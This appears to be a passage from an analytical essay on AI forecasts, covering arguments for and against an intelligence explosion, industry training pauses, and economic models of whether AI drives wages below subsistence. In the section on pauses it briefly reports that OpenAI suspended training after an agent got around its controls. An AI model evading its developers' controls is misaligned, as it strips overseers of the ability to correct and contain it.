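The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumption in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis". An intelligence explosion requires each round of improvement to lead to another of similar size or larger, but he argues that improvements usually get harder to find as research continues, because people find the easy ideas first. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

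The same history can also support the opposite conclusion. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while transistor density doubled about twenty times. Ideas did get harder to find, but each doubling of research effort still went with about five doublings of density. If the chips had done the research themselves, with effort growing as fast as density, progress would have accelerated.

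Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* asks whether, once AI does the research, better software adds research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find. Thorstad is right that nobody can assume it does. For AI algorithms, Cunningham and colleagues use a return of 1, not 5, which leaves very little margin for other obstacles.

His other main objection is that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the computation. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55%, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that step needed no computation at all, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a *growth spurt*, in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve uses nearly all the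 computation.

They list other possible bottlenecks, including data, chips for experiments, and people's judgement about which ideas to try, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. This is the most direct reply to Thorstad so far, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Judgement may also be less of an obstacle than it seemed. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cites preliminary tests in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research ideas, though only on tasks with verifiable answers.

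Even if the loop sustained itself, it might improve AI only in a narrow range of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from those that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might become far better than people at making training cheaper but not at negotiating contracts or teaching children, because it would still lack data on those activities. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive well before human-level AI. Lifland expects only a short gap, partly because he thinks AI would also automate the design and production of hardware.

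### What pauses do to the dates

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have applied only if companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its members hadn't settled whether to allow for government intervention or other deliberate delays, and some had explicitly left them out. This makes comparisons with their older medians slightly unreliable.

The condition soon became important. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it suspended more in September after an agent got around its controls. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, and President Trump opposed it. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers the same period, so these pauses seem to have been too short or too limited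 to offset the acceleration.

A longer pause would delay a milestone by at most about the length of the pause if companies kept buying chips and could resume where they had stopped. They might partly catch up, since they would restart with more computing power. If only one company paused, the date might hardly change, because the forecasts concern whichever company is in the lead. By contrast, a limit on using AI for research would weaken the loop, and the delay would grow for as long as the limit lasted.

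The published dates don't account for any of this, so a superhuman AI researcher is less likely to arrive in 2027 than the group's forecasts suggest. If 2027 passes without one, people will have to decide whether the pauses of 2026 and 2027 were long enough to excuse the forecast. The AI Futures Project hasn't said how long that would be.

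## When human labour would lose its market value

If an AI company had a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, nearly everyone outside AI research would still have a job the next day. People who predict that AI will make human labour obsolete are predicting something further, and they may mean any of three things:

- Machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people, which is the surveys' FAOL (a 50% chance by 2098 in the latest one).
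- Most people can't earn enough from their work to live on.
- Labour's share of total income, now roughly 60% in rich countries, falls to zero.

Human-level AI alone would not bring about any of these outcomes. AI that matches people at intellectual work might cost more than they do, and it might not be able to do physical work such as repairing a boiler. The second and third outcomes can also occur separately. If wages double while the economy grows a thousandfold, labour's share of income falls from 60% to about 0.1%, but workers can buy twice as much as before.

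### Workers and horses

The economist Wassily Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, expected people to become less important in production, as farm horses did until tractors replaced them.

Horses had survived earlier new technologies. According to *Learning more from horse employment history*, a post on LessWrong, a horse could pull 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, yet demand for horses in England held steady or grew. Railways replaced most long-distance coaches, including all but one of the 29 that ran daily between Liverpool and Manchester. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Then the internal combustion engine replaced horses in almost all their work. By 1960 the number of horses in the United States had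 fallen by 85% from its peak.

The history of job creation is weak evidence about what would happen to workers if a machine could do everything they do. Economists often point out that technology has created new jobs for people for two centuries, but it also created new jobs for horses until about 1910.

People differ from horses in important ways. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people can use new technology to become more productive, that AI is a less perfect substitute for a person than an engine was for a horse, and that people will own the AI and spend some of the proceeds on things other people make. The first two differences could shrink as AI improves, and the third helps only people who own AI or have something to sell to its owners.

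### What comparative advantage guarantees

The usual reply to Leontief is *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a person can draft one contract or translate two pages in an hour, while a machine can draft ten contracts or translate 100 pages. In the time each takes to draft one contract, the person could translate two pages and the machine could translate ten. Output is therefore highest if the person drafts contracts and the machine concentrates on translation.

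But each contract the person drafts saves only six minutes of machine time, so an employer will pay at most the price of those six minutes for an hour of human work:

| Price of an hour of machine time | Highest wage for an hour of human work |
|---|---|
| $200 | $20 |
| $50 | $5 |
| $5 | $0.50 |

The person has the same comparative advantage in every row. If she needs $10 an hour to live, only the wage in the first row is enough. If hiring and supervising her costs more than 50 cents an hour, the employer in the last row won't hire her, which is roughly what happens to unmodified people under Stross's Economics 2.0.

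Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, however low. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law ensures as many jobs as there are people who want them. A reader of *AGI will not make labor worthless* told its author that comparative advantage guaranteed work but not enough to eat, and the author agreed.

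Cheap machines also make goods cheaper. The person in the example can always earn the price of one contract an hour, so she is no worse off if food and rent fall as fast as the price of contracts. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but horses were still replaced. In the comments on *Learning more from horse employment history*, its author suggests that the other costs of a horse, such as stabling, vets and the farmer's time, did not fall in the same way. Housing might be the equivalent for people, because machines can't make more land where people want to live.

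### Hanson: wages that rise and then fall

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson models an economy in which machines raise wages for a long time and then lower them. He assumes that all jobs complement one another, so a machine that does one job better makes the others more valuable, but it also replaces whoever used to do that job. While computers are expensive, they do few jobs and the first effect is larger, so wages rise. Once they are cheap enough to do human work in general, investors keep adding machine workers until a human worker earns no more than a computer does.

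After that, wages fall with the price of computers. Hanson assumes this price halves every two years, which would cut a wage of $30 an hour to under $1 in a decade. Meanwhile, the economy grows much faster because machine workers can be manufactured. In his example, the time it takes to double falls from 16 years to 18 months.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson describes the tasks that machines do best as a rising ocean, much like Moravec's flood. If many human jobs are about equally hard for machines, a small rise covers them all. In his paper's example, people's advantage over machines is only three times greater in a fairly hard job than in a fairly easy one. If output per person grows by 22% a year, machines then go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years.

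In Hanson's model, wages keep rising if people go on paying for services that only a human can provide. If those services always take 5% of income, the economy doubles every 27 months and wages eventually grow with it. Hanson left out new kinds of jobs, but these would support wages only if machines couldn't do them too.

Even if wages fall, people who own a constant share of the machines get richer as fast as the economy grows, and Hanson thinks a small part of this wealth would be enough for people to live comfortably. But in his model, people with no savings have only their wages.

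### Korinek and Suh: a race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Automation starts with the tasks that need the least and moves up the ranking. Each newly automated task makes the economy more productive, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which puts downward pressure on wages. Building more machines, factories and computers pushes wages back up by making labour scarcer relative to this capital.

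In one example, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour. When machines can do half of the tasks, capital is plentiful in that half and workers are scarce in the other. Wages rise until machines can do about four-fifths of the tasks, then fall by about 85%. The fall is complete when machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks. Each automated task then gets as much capital as each remaining task gets labour, so an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. People are still essential for the other 9% of tasks, so wages could collapse without full automation of labour (FAOL).

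Korinek and Suh then simulate two AGI scenarios, with full automation after 20 years and after five, based on Geoffrey Hinton's estimate in May 2023. In the slower scenario, wages rise a little and then collapse before machines can do everything. In the faster one, they collapse after about three years. With the paper's starting values, the final wage works out at about 36% of the original, so someone who earned $30 an hour would earn about $11, while the economy grew by 18% a year. The model takes the pace of automation as given, so its results are not evidence that Hinton's estimate is right.

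The result depends heavily on the assumption that human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If there is always a tail of harder tasks, wages depend on how quickly automation eats into it. These are the long-run growth rates that their formulas give with the same starting values:

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks only people can do | Wage growth per year | Output growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
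| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% | 18% |
| More than 18% | Wages fall to the level of machines and stay there | 18% |

Faster automation is good for workers up to 9% a year and bad for them beyond that. At 15%, wages grow for ever, yet labour's share of income shrinks towards zero because output grows three times as fast. (The paper says that labour's share approaches one in this range, which must be a slip, since wages can't take over an economy that is outgrowing them.)

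Several changes to the model can prevent or reverse the collapse. If AI automates many tasks quickly but takes much longer to automate the rest, wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, when enough new capital has made labour scarce again. If AI also automates research, technology improves so fast that even a worker who is worth no more than a machine becomes well paid. A government could also hold back automation to keep wages growing, but the economy would eventually produce only a small fraction of what it could have produced with full automation.

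A resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, has the opposite effect. When Korinek and Suh give such a resource a 10% share of production, wages peak after about ten years even in their gentlest scenario, where the share of human-only tasks falls by 1% a year. In this scenario, labour is no longer scarce after 25 years.

### Restrepo: wages limited by the cost of computation

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) looks at the economy long after AGI arrives. It assumes that some finite amount of computation can do any kind of human work, and that the supply of computation grows without limit. It calls work *bottleneck* work if the economy needs more of it to keep growing, as with energy or logistics, and *supplementary* work if the economy doesn't, as may be true of literature or hospitality.

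Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, since otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back everything else. People may continue alongside them, or do supplementary work that isn't worth automating. Either way, nobody will pay a worker more than it would cost to do the work by computer:

highest wage = computation needed to replace an hour of work × price of that computation

The contracts example follows this rule, with six minutes of machine time as the computation. In Restrepo's model, wages settle at or below this ceiling while output grows with the supply of computation, so labour's share of income goes to zero.

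He estimates that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations a second, citing a count from early 2023, and that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18. At the low figure, eight billion people's brains perform 8 × 10^25 operations a second. If the stock of computing doubled every year, it would match that total around 2039, and labour's share could then be at most half. The limit would fall to 1% by about 2046. Using the high figure, both dates would be about seven years later. These dates also assume that AI can do all the work by then.

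Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce things the old way, and earn their old wages. This argument assumes the zone has everything it needs, but if AI companies have bid up the price of land and energy, its members can't afford to farm as they used to. The conclusion also applies only to total wages, so accountants could lose most of their pay while nurses gained more than the accountants lost.

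In *Discussion*, their published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They note that Restrepo compares an economy with AGI to one without any automation, whereas today's workers already earn more because of the machines they use. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job, and that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to change how income is divided.

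Wages keep falling in Hanson's model but not in Restrepo's, mainly because the two differ on how useful additional computers are. In Hanson's model, each extra computer is less useful than the last, so its earnings fall along with its price, and wages fall too. In Restrepo's, each extra computer is as useful as the one before, so the price of its services settles at a fixed level. Restrepo's assumption seems too optimistic for the very long run, when land, energy or raw materials would presumably run short.

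How much this matters depends on the size of the shortage. Consider an example with the standard production function that Epoch AI uses, in which labour contributes 60% of output, capital 30% and land 10%. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by a thousand and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94%. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only half, and doubling productivity makes up the loss. Barnett therefore thinks technology could keep wages up for many years. He expects them to fall eventually because technology must reach physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output by 10^129 in 30,000 years. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will be below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125.

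### The wage ceiling in dollars

Restrepo's formula gives a rough figure for today. The calculation assumes that an H100 (10^15 operations a second) costs $2.50 an hour to rent, is never idle, and runs software as efficient as the brain. It also assumes that the price of computing halves every two years. The first row of the table uses Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, and the others use the two ends of Restrepo's range.

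| Operations per second to replace one worker | H100s needed | Wage ceiling in 2026 | Year the ceiling reaches $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | $2.50 | Already below |
| 10^16 | 10 | $25 | 2029 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | $2,500 | 2042 |

The first row's ceiling of $2.50 an hour applies only to work that AI can do, and no software yet lets an H100 do an accountant's job unsupervised. Once such software existed, the table would give some idea of how long accountants could keep earning their present wages.

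The software could also be much more or less efficient than a brain. If it needed a hundredth of the computation, each ceiling would fall by a factor of 100, more than a decade of cheaper chips would lower it. The two-year halving may also be optimistic. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits.

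The table also holds the rental price fixed when the software arrives, which is unrealistic. If one H100 could suddenly do the work of someone who earns $25 an hour, employers would bid its rent up towards $25. In Korinek and Suh's model of this stage, there are at first too few chips to replace everyone, so renting a chip costs as much as employing the worker it could replace. Wages then fall as companies build more chips. When machines have completely taken over the newly automated tasks, wages for the remaining tasks start to rise again. A shortage of chips would therefore soften the fall in wages but not prevent it.

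### What could delay it or exempt some work

The shortage could last for years. If 160 million Americans work 40 hours a week, chips running day and night would have to do the work of about 38 million people working around the clock. If replacing each of those people takes ten H100s, the total is 380 million chips. With cooling, they would use about 380 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of the country's average electricity output. If yearly sales started at five million, in line with 2025 sales, and doubled every year, it would take a little over six years to sell that many chips. At the high estimate, the chips would need about ten times as much electricity as the world generates.

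AI that costs less to run than a worker may still not be worth installing. A camera system that checks loaves saves a small bakery only a few minutes of a baker's day, which may not cover the cost of setting it up. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of visual tasks that computers could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper for some of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

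Automating physical work requires robots as well as computation, but the price of robots may not protect human workers for long. A robot that cost $50,000 and worked 16 hours a day for three years would cost less than $3 an hour, before power and repairs. Plumbers are safer than translators for now because no robot can do their job, but that could change quickly if one were developed.

The law can reserve some work for people, and customers may insist on human workers. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, but doubt that all of these jobs would stay human. If AI judges were clearly fairer, leaving defendants to human judges would become hard to justify. Restrepo similarly doubts that parents would refuse a better machine doctor for a sick child because they valued the human touch. Sport seems more secure, since spectators pay to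 watch people compete, even if a machine could outrun every sprinter.

These exemptions may be too small to support everyone. If work reserved for people ended up with 5% of all income, compared with labour's 60% today, the economy would have to become 12 times as large before total pay returned to its present level. That would take about 15 years if output grew by 18% a year, and 84 years if it grew by 3%. Such work is therefore a much better safeguard if AI makes the economy boom than if AI replaces workers and growth stays ordinary.

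### The evidence so far

In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford updated their "Canaries" study of young workers and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Early substitution would look like this, because beginners often do the routine parts of a job. But other researchers attribute more of the fall in entry-level work to remote work. The two explanations are hard to separate, since jobs that can be done from home on a computer are usually also ones that AI can help with. The study's new title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and a gap among young workers doesn't show that AI will go on to replace experienced ones.

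Wu (September 2026) found no spike in graduate unemployment. This counts against a general collapse in demand for graduates, but it doesn't contradict the Stanford result. If a fifth of young graduates would normally work in the jobs most exposed to AI and 19% of those jobs disappeared, about 4% of young graduates would have to look elsewhere. If three-quarters of them found other work, unemployment would rise by about one percentage point. Some might also accept worse jobs or stay at university, and neither group would count as unemployed.

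Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Something other than writing code, perhaps testing or deciding what to build, now seems to limit how much useful software people produce. In Hanson's terms, AI is still complementing the people who do that work. The finding is about tools that programmers supervise, so it is weak evidence about AI that could also test software and decide what to build.

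Adoption by firms is still fairly low. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the share of American firms that told the Census they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the question unchanged. McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. A firm can count as a user when a few employees draft emails with a chatbot, so even 100% adoption wouldn't mean that machines had replaced anyone. The low figures mainly show that most firms have not yet tried to reorganise their work around AI, so today's employment statistics are a poor guide to what AI could do.

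Paid freelance projects are a more direct test of whether AI can replace a worker. In October 2025 Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, which gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as design, architecture and video. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. Agents have improved a great deal since, so current ones would probably score higher. The test also gives no credit for nearly finished projects, although a freelancer might need only an hour to finish one that used to take a week. Clients might then need far fewer freelancers, or order far more projects, long before AI could do the whole job alone.
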